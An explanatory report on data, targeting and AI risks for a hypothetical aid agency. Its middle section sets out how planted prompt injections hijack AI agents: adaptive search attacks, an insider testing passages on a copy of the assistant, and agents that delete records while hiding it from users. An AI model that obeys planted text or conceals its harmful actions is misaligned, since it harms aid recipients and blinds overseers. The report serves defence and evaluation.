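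The agency would move each fingerprint to the household's card and delete its central copies. It would then have to find duplicates some other way. It could add up eligibility scores on paper, since its formula has only three parts. The chatbot could keep giving payment dates that staff had checked that week, but it would send every question about a particular family's claim to a person.

These measures would cost Tamarisk little because it is small. An agency with a million recipients and similar reporting would need about 25 people just to enter the changes, and each of them would need access to the list. Some might take bribes or lose their passwords.

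### The case for keeping the data and the AI

The food theft in Ethiopia suggests that collecting less data is not always safer, because data about recipients can protect them from people who steal their food. WFP had only district totals, so investigators had few personal records to check.

Aid agencies also depend on voluntary contributions, and Wang and colleagues accept that donors must be able to trust the distribution system. They argue that most audits need only the total distributed and proof that it went to registered people. Requiring that proof would have made some of the theft in Ethiopia harder, because officials would have needed a signed record from a recipient's card for each ration.

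But totals would not have exposed the manipulation in Colombia. Camacho and Conover found the 45,000 suspicious interviews by comparing individual answers. Even in Wang and colleagues' system, the registration station needs enough information to judge eligibility. An agency could keep the individual records for a fixed period, away from the distribution sites, and let only a few investigators search them. The database would still be worth stealing, but it would be smaller and the agency would hold it for less time.

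Duplicate claims take places from other families. Suppose Tamarisk pays $50 a month for each place, and 300 of its 10,000 places go to households that already have one. The duplicates take $15,000 a month that could support 300 more families. When the software wrongly flags an honest applicant, the place goes to someone else on the waiting list, so the number of families receiving cash stays the same. Judged only by the number of families helped, Tamarisk should tolerate quite a few false alarms to stop duplicates. But the wrongly flagged family still loses its place, which is harder to accept if nobody can tell it why. Whether deduplication is worthwhile depends heavily on how quickly staff can correct a mistake.

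Agencies that forgo automation may leave people without any help. There were more than 117 million forcibly displaced people in 2024, according to Newsday, and Signpost's apps and social media channels had reached 18 million people since 2015. The International Rescue Committee sees enormous promise in AI that can translate instantly, support overwhelmed staff and anticipate crises, but it warns that aid work can leave "no margin for error".

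If Tamarisk's chatbot received 1,000 questions a day and staff needed five minutes for each, replacing it would take more than ten full-time employees. If the agency could afford only two, they would answer about 190 questions a day. The other 810 people would get no reply that day, and some would act on a rumour or pay a broker. A chatbot that answered all 1,000 and got 2% wrong would mislead 20 people. Which is worse depends on what people ask. Most could safely wait a day to learn whether they need to bring a photograph, but either a wrong answer or no answer may harm a family deciding whether to cross a front line tonight.

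## Does measured resistance hold against a persistent attacker?

If Tamarisk's assistant obeyed only 0.2% of planted passages, the agency could reasonably let it keep editing the payment list. People who rely on limits doubt that the rate would stay that low against an attacker who keeps rewriting a passage until it works. Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, and a defence trained to stop everything on that list can still be almost as easy to fool with new attacks.

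### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell models they train to resist such attacks.

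Their main method was an automated search. A language model proposed several passages, the defended system processed them, and a second model scored how close each came to the attacker's goal. The first model then revised the most promising passages and tried again, up to 800 times. For some defences, the researchers instead trained the attacking model on its own results.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Adaptive attack success |
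|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions and markers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the others |
| Checks kept secret from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

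MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but the search got past it in 96% of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a case counted as a success for the search if any of its attempts worked. The 96% is therefore not the chance that a single planted passage succeeds. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, the search typically needed 13 attempts.

GPT-5 Mini held out better. The search succeeded against it in 75% of cases without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting, which marks outside text. Spotlighting might have helped, though results varied a lot between runs of the search. The filters also made the agents less useful. With Protect AI's filter, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a cheap way to stop unsophisticated attackers.

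The researchers also offered $20,000 in prizes to human attackers, and over 500 people took part. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, but this compares many people's attempts with a single run of a program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

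Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past eight defences, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. The two studies give buyers good reason to ignore a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks. They don't establish that today's best models would be as easy to attack, because the models they tested are now old. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attacker generous help, including the filters' confidence scores. They left out designs like CaMeL, against which attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios, so they didn't directly compare training models to resist attacks with limiting what models can do.

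### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by Gray Swan. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They planted text in emails, web pages, code and other material. In the 41 scenarios, agents used tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen.

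The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's family predicted its resistance better than its general ability did. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady pace, so the attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply concealed this from the user. For example, an agent asked to check for urgent emails might mark one about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked the action and a language model judged the reply, although seven scenarios checked only the action. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read the reply and not the long record of the agent's actions. At Tamarisk, the employee might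 read that the assistant had entered 14 births and nine moves, while the forty deletions appeared only in the payment system's log.

This second condition means that the published rates understate how often agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 concealed it in only about a quarter, so its 0.5% corresponds to harmful actions in about

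0.5% / 0.24 ≈ 2% of attempts

An employee who noticed a deletion could reverse it the same day, but a payment to a thief may be gone by then.

Dziemian and colleagues call their test more permissive than real conditions. Participants could see the whole conversation around the planted text and knew exactly which command they had to trigger, details an outsider would have to discover first. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally surround their models. The researchers therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one chance to influence the agent. That bound holds only for attackers no better than the participants, and a later test found a much better attacker.

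### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked against Opus 4.5. With only small changes, one template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

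An attack developed on a weak model is therefore unlikely to work on a strong one, but text that breaks a strong model can be reused against almost all the others, including one run by an aid agency the attacker never had in mind. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the American government centre that helped to analyse the data, recommends such comparisons to organisations choosing a model.

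### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the rate for Opus 4.5, the chance of at least one success is 39% over 100 attempts and 92% over 500. Even such a low rate would then offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

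However, attempts are rarely independent. The next table applies the formula to single-attempt success rates and compares the results with what testers measured. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder and the rest from Schneier.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
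| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower in every row, and the competition shows how unevenly the risk can be spread across tasks. People beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If they spread their attempts evenly, their success rate in those 13 was about 1.4%. An organisation whose task resembled one of the 37, chosen at random, would then face a risk over 500 attempts of

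13/37 × [1 − (1 − 0.014)^500] ≈ 35%

This is far below 92%, but it assumes the other 24 scenarios were unbeatable. Each withstood only about 320 attempts on average, so a longer attack might have beaten some of them.

Attempts may also not be independent, because attackers can learn from earlier ones and become more likely to succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half worked again. An attacker with one working passage can therefore expect reusing it to succeed far more often than 0.5% of the time.

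Tamarisk's bribed clerk sends only one report a month. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, he would have about a 6% chance of succeeding within a year, and 500 attempts would take him more than 40 years. But he, or someone he pays, could set up an imitation of the assistant with the same commercial model, test hundreds of passages on it, and submit only the one that worked best, so the agency would see only a single attempt.

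OpenAI trains a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then, with permission, attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of one item to $0.50, listed an expensive item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order.

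A criminal who doesn't care which organisation he robs can also spread his attempts across many targets. If he sends one passage to each of 1,000 organisations and it works 0.5% of the time, he can expect five successes, and no organisation will have seen more than one attempt.

### Stronger attackers and newer models

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a copy of the competition, using scenarios it had not trained on. It beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of them. Human attackers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, human attackers collectively did better than automated ones. The two results involve different models and scenarios, and GPT-Red took an enormous amount of computing to train. Even so, the success rate of human volunteers is not an upper bound on what the best automated attacker can achieve. OpenAI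 hasn't released GPT-Red, so ordinary criminals don't have it, but others may train something similar.

The same work offers some evidence that training helps. An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The same attack succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

Training a model on more attacks does not always make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on a November study in which researchers trained copies of a small model on attacks found by two tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then tried new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other copy on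 11. Training on the larger collection gave the worse result in three of the study's four comparisons. The researchers suspect that the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks, so a supplier's claim to have tested thousands of attacks may be weak evidence of resistance.

They then built a system that rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against the resulting agents less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their passages about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. Persistence still helped attackers, but much less than it had against the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The study used small models, and a sample of 40 is too small for precise rates.

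In Gray Swan's newest figures for current commercial models, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the earlier competition, so Google went from the worst result to the best in about a year, though on a different test. At the other end, attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

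Models that anyone can download generally did worse than models that companies keep on their own servers. An aid agency that runs a downloaded model on its own computers keeps recipients' data away from an outside supplier, but may get an assistant that is much easier to hijack.

Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and keeps control of the findings. It also does private testing for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model scored very poorly, which is some evidence that the partnership did not soften the results.

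Outside such comparisons, buyers depend on what developers choose to publish. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported success rates for up to 200 attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since published a figure for 15 attempts on GPT-6 Astra.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds of the competition between early 2026 and August, and a three-week contest with large prizes for hijacking agents in the form companies deploy. Unlike the first competition, that contest could show how much protection the surrounding safeguards add.

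### Would the results carry over to aid work?

None of these tests involved an aid agency's payment list. In the competition's closest scenarios, agents used tools for tasks such as shopping, health care and finance. Attacks succeeded most often in these scenarios, at a rate of 4.8% across all models, compared with 2.5% when agents wrote software.

The competition's generous conditions may also be more realistic for Tamarisk than for a large company facing strangers. The clerk knows how partner reports look, which villages each partner serves and what a normal change involves. The next month, he can check whether his passage worked by finding out which families have lost their cash. He would still have to guess the assistant's standing instructions and the exact form of its commands.

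An attacker using the public chatbot gets immediate answers and can respond to them. Cisco, a technology company, tried to make 15 models break their rules, using both single messages and longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% in conversations. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Cisco's own report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), concludes that single-message scores may be an insufficient basis for security decisions. Cisco sells security products, but not all of its results suggested greater danger. Tamarisk should test its chatbot with conversations and its assistant with documents, since a good result on one is little evidence of how well the other resists attack.

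### Languages other than English

Aid agencies often work in languages such as Arabic, Dari, Pashto, Swahili or Kurdish. Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Dziemian and colleagues measured how much weaker resistance is in these languages than in English, which is one of the most important questions for aid work.

In the competition, attempts that switched language or used text in a language other than English succeeded 1.9% of the time, among the lowest rates of the 27 strategies the researchers identified. This figure covers the use of another language as a trick, not attacks written in the language an organisation normally works in. A Japanese sentence in an English email probably looks out of place to a model, but when an instruction in Dari is planted in a Dari report, the model has to recognise it from its meaning.

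Models and filters learn from examples, and far fewer examples exist in Dari than in English. A filter might therefore miss an injection in Dari that it would catch in English, or raise more false alarms over honest reports. Vassilev lists rare dialects among the ways attackers can confuse a filter. Tamarisk could not simply treat an unusual dialect as suspicious, because some of its recipients may speak one.

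The agency could measure the gap by having fluent speakers write the same set of harmless test injections in English and in the local language. It would need many attempts to get a clear answer. If the true rates were *p*₁ = 2% in English and *p*₂ = 4% in Dari, the number needed in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual statistical standard, would be about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 1,100

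Software can run 1,100 attempts overnight, but it would be harder to find people who can write convincing injections in Dari and revise them when they fail. A small agency could reasonably ask its supplier for these results before connecting the assistant to the payment list.

### What would change each side's mind

Those who trust training should reconsider if skilled attackers usually beat the best models within a few hundred attempts, even with every safeguard on, a result the contest against deployed agents could produce. They should also worry if each new model's gains disappear as soon as testers try unfamiliar attacks.

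It is harder to say what should persuade those who rely on limits. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in a test never proves it is robust. Schneier thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A supporter of limits could accept training for one specific task if well-paid attackers who knew the defence spent months on it and almost never succeeded.

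The more harm the assistant can do, the rarer successful attacks need to be. Suppose the clerk has a 10% chance of success in a year, and Tamarisk pays each of its 10,000 households $50 a month. If he could make the assistant delete the whole list, families could lose $500,000 before the next payment, an expected loss of $50,000 a year. If ordinary software limited the assistant to removing ten households per report, one success would cost families $500, an expected loss of $50 a year.

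To get the same result from resistance alone, Tamarisk would have to cut the clerk's chance of success to 0.01% a year. Showing that by testing would take about 30,000 simulated year-long campaigns with no successes. The limit on removals is much easier to check, though staff would have to handle the exceptions if a flood displaced fifty families at once.

No such limit can contain the harm from a false answer by the public chatbot. Tamarisk has to rely on the model's resistance to manipulation unless it restricts the chatbot to answers written by staff.

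## Must eligibility rules be secret to resist gaming?

Even if Tamarisk limited how many households its assistant can remove, the firewood seller's family could still deny that the father has paid work. That answer is worth three points, and the family would lie only if it knew or guessed that the question counts toward its score. Tamarisk could keep its formula secret and retrain it on new data as people learn to game it. It could publish a formula designed to stay accurate when people respond to it. Or it could stop trying to identify the poorest households one by one and give aid by area, on neighbours' advice, or to everyone.

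### How gaming changes a ranking

In the model that Björkegren and colleagues published in 2020, people change a behaviour for as long as the higher score is worth the trouble. Suppose Tamarisk added points for every week in the past two months in which a household bought no phone credit, because poorer families go without it more often. Let *x* be the number of such weeks when nothing depends on it, *b* the points for each week, and *c* how hard the household finds it to change. If adding *s* weeks costs the household ½*cs*², measured in points, it does best by choosing

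*s* = *b*/*c*

and its score rises by *b* × *s* = *b*²/*c*. People therefore change a behaviour more when it carries more weight in the rule, and less when it is costly to change.

At *b* = 2, a household with *c* = 1 gains 4 points and one with *c* = 4 gains only 1. The first household might find gaming easier because it owns a second phone and can move its calls there, while a family with one phone would have to stop calling people.

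| | Honest weeks without credit | Cost *c* | Score at *b* = 2, honest | Score at *b* = 2, gamed | Score at *b* = 1, honest | Score at *b* = 1, gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-phone family | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Two-phone family | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

At the higher weight, gaming puts the better-off family ahead. Halving the weight cuts both gains to a quarter and restores the right order. But it also halves the useful signal. Without gaming, the gap between the families shrinks from two points to one, so mistakes in the rest of the formula matter more.

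The ranking changes because gaming is harder for one family than for the other. If *c* were 1 for both, both would gain 4 points and the poorer family would still lead, by 10 to 8. Tamarisk could raise its cut-off by 4 points and choose the same people as before, although each family would have wasted effort worth 2 points. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a population with equal gaming ability and likewise found that accuracy did not fall but people wasted effort.

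Costs are rarely equal in practice. A family that refuses to lie effectively has a very high *c*, so gaming tends to push honest people down the list. Occasionally the differences help. Someone without a job gives up less by queuing for a day, so willingness to queue is some evidence of need, and a good rule might give it more weight.

### A rule that allows for gaming

An ordinary eligibility score uses the constant *a* and the weight *b* that bring *a* + *bx* as close as possible to each household's true need, *y*. Björkegren and colleagues instead choose *a* and *b* to minimise the average of

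[*y* − *a* − *b*(*x* + *b*/*c*)]²

This is the squared gap between a household's need and the score it would have after gaming. The weight *b* now appears twice, because raising it makes the score more sensitive to need and gives people more reason to game. With several behaviours, *x* and *b* become lists and *c* becomes a table of costs, but the calculation is the same. The resulting rule usually gives less weight to behaviours that some people can change much more easily than other people can.

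Leaving out every behaviour that people can change would be easier, but in Björkegren and colleagues' simulations this sometimes left nothing that predicted the outcome well enough to include in the formula.

An agency that adopts such a rule has to stick to it. Once people see a low weight, they game less, so the data become more reliable and the agency will be tempted to raise the weight again. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* describes this temptation and names government targeting as a setting where a rule's designer can commit to resisting it. Publishing the formula would probably help Tamarisk resist, because everyone could see a change.

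### The experiment in Kenya

An agency can fit such a rule only if it has some idea how hard each behaviour is to change. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a revised version of the 2020 paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this by paying people to change their behaviour. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use, from calls and texts to battery level. In some weeks everyone received a flat payment. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen reward, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.

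The table converts the estimated costs into the change a typical participant would make for a reward of one cent each time.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost *c* | Extra per week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People could change their texting more easily than their calling. Simple counts were also easier to change than measures of how much a person's habits varied from day to day. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th, and such differences distort a ranking.

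In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it predicted from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. Some participants learned only what the app was predicting. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how changes in their phone use would affect their payment.

The standard formula for income added 0.625 cents for each call made, deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added a little for each text received. The robust formula kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107 cents and left out texts received. It also deducted a small amount for evening texts, which were slightly harder to change.

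### How much accuracy disclosure cost

Björkegren and colleagues compared each payment with the amount that the person's true characteristics called for. These are the typical errors across all the characteristics they tested:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching from a secret standard rule to a published robust one would raise an organisation's error by 9.3%. The 2020 version put this second figure at about 8%, which readers may still come across. Neither figure is precise, and the statistical margin around 9.3% runs from about 1% to 18%.

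In the online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues report results for only the people whom the app had never paid to change the behaviours in the formula. In this group, disclosure didn't raise the error of either rule. The standard rule's error was $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, though the $5.12 figure is especially uncertain. The robust rule still did better when both were disclosed, with an error of $4.11. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the robust rule than for any particular estimate of how much disclosure raises error.

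The researchers also chose which characteristics to test partly by whether the two formulas differed enough to compare. They acknowledge that this favours rules sensitive to gaming. A typical rule might therefore lose less than 23%.

Few aid agencies could run a months-long experiment to measure the cost of changing each behaviour. The researchers tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. The guesses correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30). Still, in a simulation of the disclosed income rule, using them cut the error from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 achieved with measured costs. The guesses made almost no difference for a rule that predicted intelligence. Tamarisk could learn something useful in an afternoon by asking its interviewers which answers families find easiest to falsify.

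### How far a rewards app resembles aid

Björkegren and colleagues designed the app to imitate digital credit, in which lenders use phone records to decide whom to lend to. As in an aid programme, people could get real money by changing what a formula measured. But the app openly invited them to try, and most of the money on offer was for a week's effort. A family that might receive $50 a month from Tamarisk has far more to gain, and may also fear losing its place if someone catches it lying.

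Changing phone behaviour also differs from lying in an interview, because a participant had to actually send 29 more texts, whereas the firewood seller only has to say he has no work. His conscience and the risk of discovery may deter him, but the experiment measured neither. The app also wasn't good at telling rich from poor. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in participants' incomes, which the researchers attributed partly to the group being small, fairly similar and observed only briefly.

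The payments rose smoothly with the score, but most aid programmes have a cut-off, and lowering a weight can then exclude honest families while still admitting those who lie. Suppose Tamarisk cut the points for having no earner from three to one and kept its cut-off at six. The firewood seller's family, with two small children and an earthen floor, could still claim to have no earner and qualify with exactly six points. An honest family with two small children, no earner and a cement floor would drop from seven points to five and lose its cash. Tamarisk would have to refit the weights and the cut-off together, and test them on families like these, before it published anything.

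### The case for secrecy

Secrecy worked fairly well in Kenya over a single week. Among participants who did not know the formula, 61% of the measured changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction for earning more, while 75% went in the right direction among those who knew it. Many of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but the overall pattern suggests that people struggled to guess what a high earner's phone use looks like. In Indonesia, which keeps its formula secret, reported television ownership fell only slightly after the census asked about it.

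A secret formula can also use many more traits than an agency could explain, and retraining keeps it up to date as the signs of poverty change. For a short emergency programme, the agency may need to keep the formula secret for only a few weeks.

Given more time, someone will probably work out the formula. Björkegren and colleagues retell a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who studied a digital lender's decisions for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate test cases. He then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. An aid broker could learn the formula the same way, from the families he registers. Colombia's municipal officials didn't have to experiment, because the government had explained the formula to them.

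A leak to a few people can distort a ranking more than full publication would. If two families with *c* = 1 both know that *b* = 2, both gain 4 points and their order stays the same. If only one family has paid a broker for the formula, only it gains.

Each time a formula is retrained to correct for what people have learned, the new version assumes that they will go on behaving as they did under the last one. Björkegren and colleagues built a simulation to show how badly this can go. The formula first relied on an easily changed behaviour, almost abandoned it when people gamed it, then relied on it again once they had stopped. Every version fitted the latest data well but failed as soon as people responded, and the formula was still swinging back and forth after 1,000 rounds.

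Retraining did better in simulations based on the Kenyan data. After about four rounds, the retrained rule was nearly as accurate as the robust rule, but further rounds made it worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule ended up less accurate than it had been before any retraining. An aid agency that retrains once a year would need about four years to reach the highest accuracy, and would pay many of the wrong families in the meantime.

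### Togo's phone-based payments

Togo's government used a complicated score like this to distribute real aid through Novissi, an emergency cash programme. It launched Novissi in April 2020, when its COVID-19 restrictions stopped many people from working. People registered by phone and received about $10 every two weeks through mobile money. The government had no register of poor households, so it first used the occupations people had given in a voter registry. People could not have misreported their jobs to qualify for Novissi, because the registry was last updated in late 2019, before the programme existed.

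*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers helped the government choose recipients when it extended Novissi to poor rural areas. They first used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards, matched the answers to phone company records and trained a model to predict poverty from phone use. The model scored the other subscribers, and those it predicted to be poorest had priority.

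The budget covered 29% of people in those areas. The table shows what share of the poorest 29% each method would have missed, in the actual rural programme and in a simulated national one.

| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
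| People in the poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| People who spend least on their phones | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

The phone-based model did best in the rural programme but still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. Aiken and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.70, which means the model would rank a randomly chosen poor person as poorer than a randomly chosen better-off person 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These rural results are also uncertain because the researchers judged poverty by a survey-based formula that captures only about 48% of the variation in consumption.

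Nationally, giving all the cash to farm workers would have worked slightly better than the phone model. But that comparison assumes people report their occupations honestly. If the government announced that farm workers would get cash, some taxi drivers would claim on the form to be farmers.

It is unclear how much the government told applicants about the phone score, and there appears to be no published evidence that anyone later gamed it. That is only mildly reassuring, because people had little time to learn how the score worked and could not change phone records made before they heard about the programme. A permanent programme would give them the time and the motive to game it. Aiken and colleagues warn that people might game the simpler rule based on phone spending if the government used it repeatedly.

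The model would also need regular retraining even if nobody gamed it. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10% to 14%, a loss nearly as large as the model's advantage over choosing recipients by area.

### Simple, community-based and universal aid

Togo's figures help the case for giving up fine targeting. In the national simulation, paying everyone in the poorest cantons missed 52% of the poorest people, only two percentage points more than the phone model. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* describes how researchers can estimate the wealth of small areas from satellite images, even where no survey exists. A family can't make its whole district look poorer in those images, though it might give a false address. Targeting by area does much worse when nearly everyone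 lives in equally poor places, as in the rural programme.

Simple rules are also easier for other people to check. If a programme covers every household with a child under five, neighbours know which households qualify. Björkegren and colleagues cite research showing that when a programme's officials are corrupt, adding signs of poverty to the rule can make targeting worse, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. At Tamarisk, a bribed interviewer can cheat more easily with a twenty-question form than with one question about children.

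Community-based targeting goes further by asking local people to decide who is poorest. They may know that the firewood seller earns very little, which Tamarisk's formula leaves out, and they are harder to fool about whether he works. But a village chief can favour his relatives, and a family that arrived last month may have nobody to speak for it. Gaming would then mean winning over the people at the meeting, which is easier for people with influence than for newcomers. The same unequal difficulty would distort the ranking, and there would be no formula for anyone to inspect afterwards.

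Universal aid removes the reason to look poor. People could still register twice or invent households, so Tamarisk would still need deduplication. The main objection is cost. If 25,000 households lived in the district, Tamarisk's monthly budget of $500,000 would give them $20 each, instead of giving 10,000 households $50 each.

Whether the poor lose by this depends on how accurate the targeting is. Under universal aid, their share of the money equals their share of the population, so targeting gives them more only if they get a larger share of the places. If the poorest 10,000 households make up 40% of Tamarisk's district, a formula that gives them 60% of the places sends them $300,000 a month, compared with $200,000 under universal aid. If gaming cut their share of the places to 40%, the formula would send them no more than universal aid would, and 6,000 of the poorest households would get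 nothing.

Novissi was well above that point. The poorest 29% would get about 47% of the places. Aiken and colleagues assume a budget of $4 million and 154,238 registered people, or about $26 each if everyone is paid and $89 each if only 29% are. If the survey's accuracy held among those who registered, a poor person would get a certain $26 if everyone were paid, or a 47% chance of $89 under targeting, worth $42 on average. Targeting gives the poor more in total, but someone who needs food this week might reasonably prefer the $26.

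### What a rejected family is owed

European Union data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. A family's moral claim to that information does not depend on where it lives. If an interviewer wrongly recorded that the mother has a job, she can correct the mistake only if she learns that this is why Tamarisk turned her family down. The Kenyan experiment measured how much disclosure reduces accuracy, but not what an agency gains when people can correct its records. The net loss from openness could therefore be smaller than 9.3%, or zero.

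Publishing a formula doesn't always explain a decision. In Kenya, the researchers limited each formula to three behaviours, partly so that people could read it on a small screen. A list of hundreds of weights for a Togolese subscriber's call records would satisfy a demand for openness, but she could hardly use it to spot an error, and it would be more useful to a broker with a computer.

An agency can also show a family the answers it has recorded without revealing how many points each one is worth. The mother could then correct her record, and a would-be cheat would learn which questions matter but not how much. This is a sensible compromise for a complicated score in a short emergency, when the weights have little time to leak.

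Tamarisk's formula has only three parts, and its programme runs every month. Its interviewers know the questions, and a few families who compared their answers and results could work out how many points each answer earns. Secrecy would mostly keep the formula from people with no connections, so Tamarisk should publish it. Tamarisk should also refit the weights and cut-off to allow for false answers about paid work, and tell each rejected family which answers it recorded and how many points they earned.

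## Can human checks catch a manipulated system?

Showing a rejected family the answers Tamarisk recorded helps only if someone at the agency acts when the family reports a mistake. Most of the other defences also depend on someone to read a filter's alarms, confirm an update that CaMeL's policy has stopped, or approve the actions of an agent that has all three risky properties in Meta's Rule of Two. If those people approve nearly everything, the checks add delay but little protection.

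### Approval fatigue

Programmers have the most experience approving an agent's actions, because their agents often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. After dozens of requests, many people stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

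A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they may give more thought to a few large decisions than to a stream of small ones. (They may also reject a plan just because they would do the job differently.)

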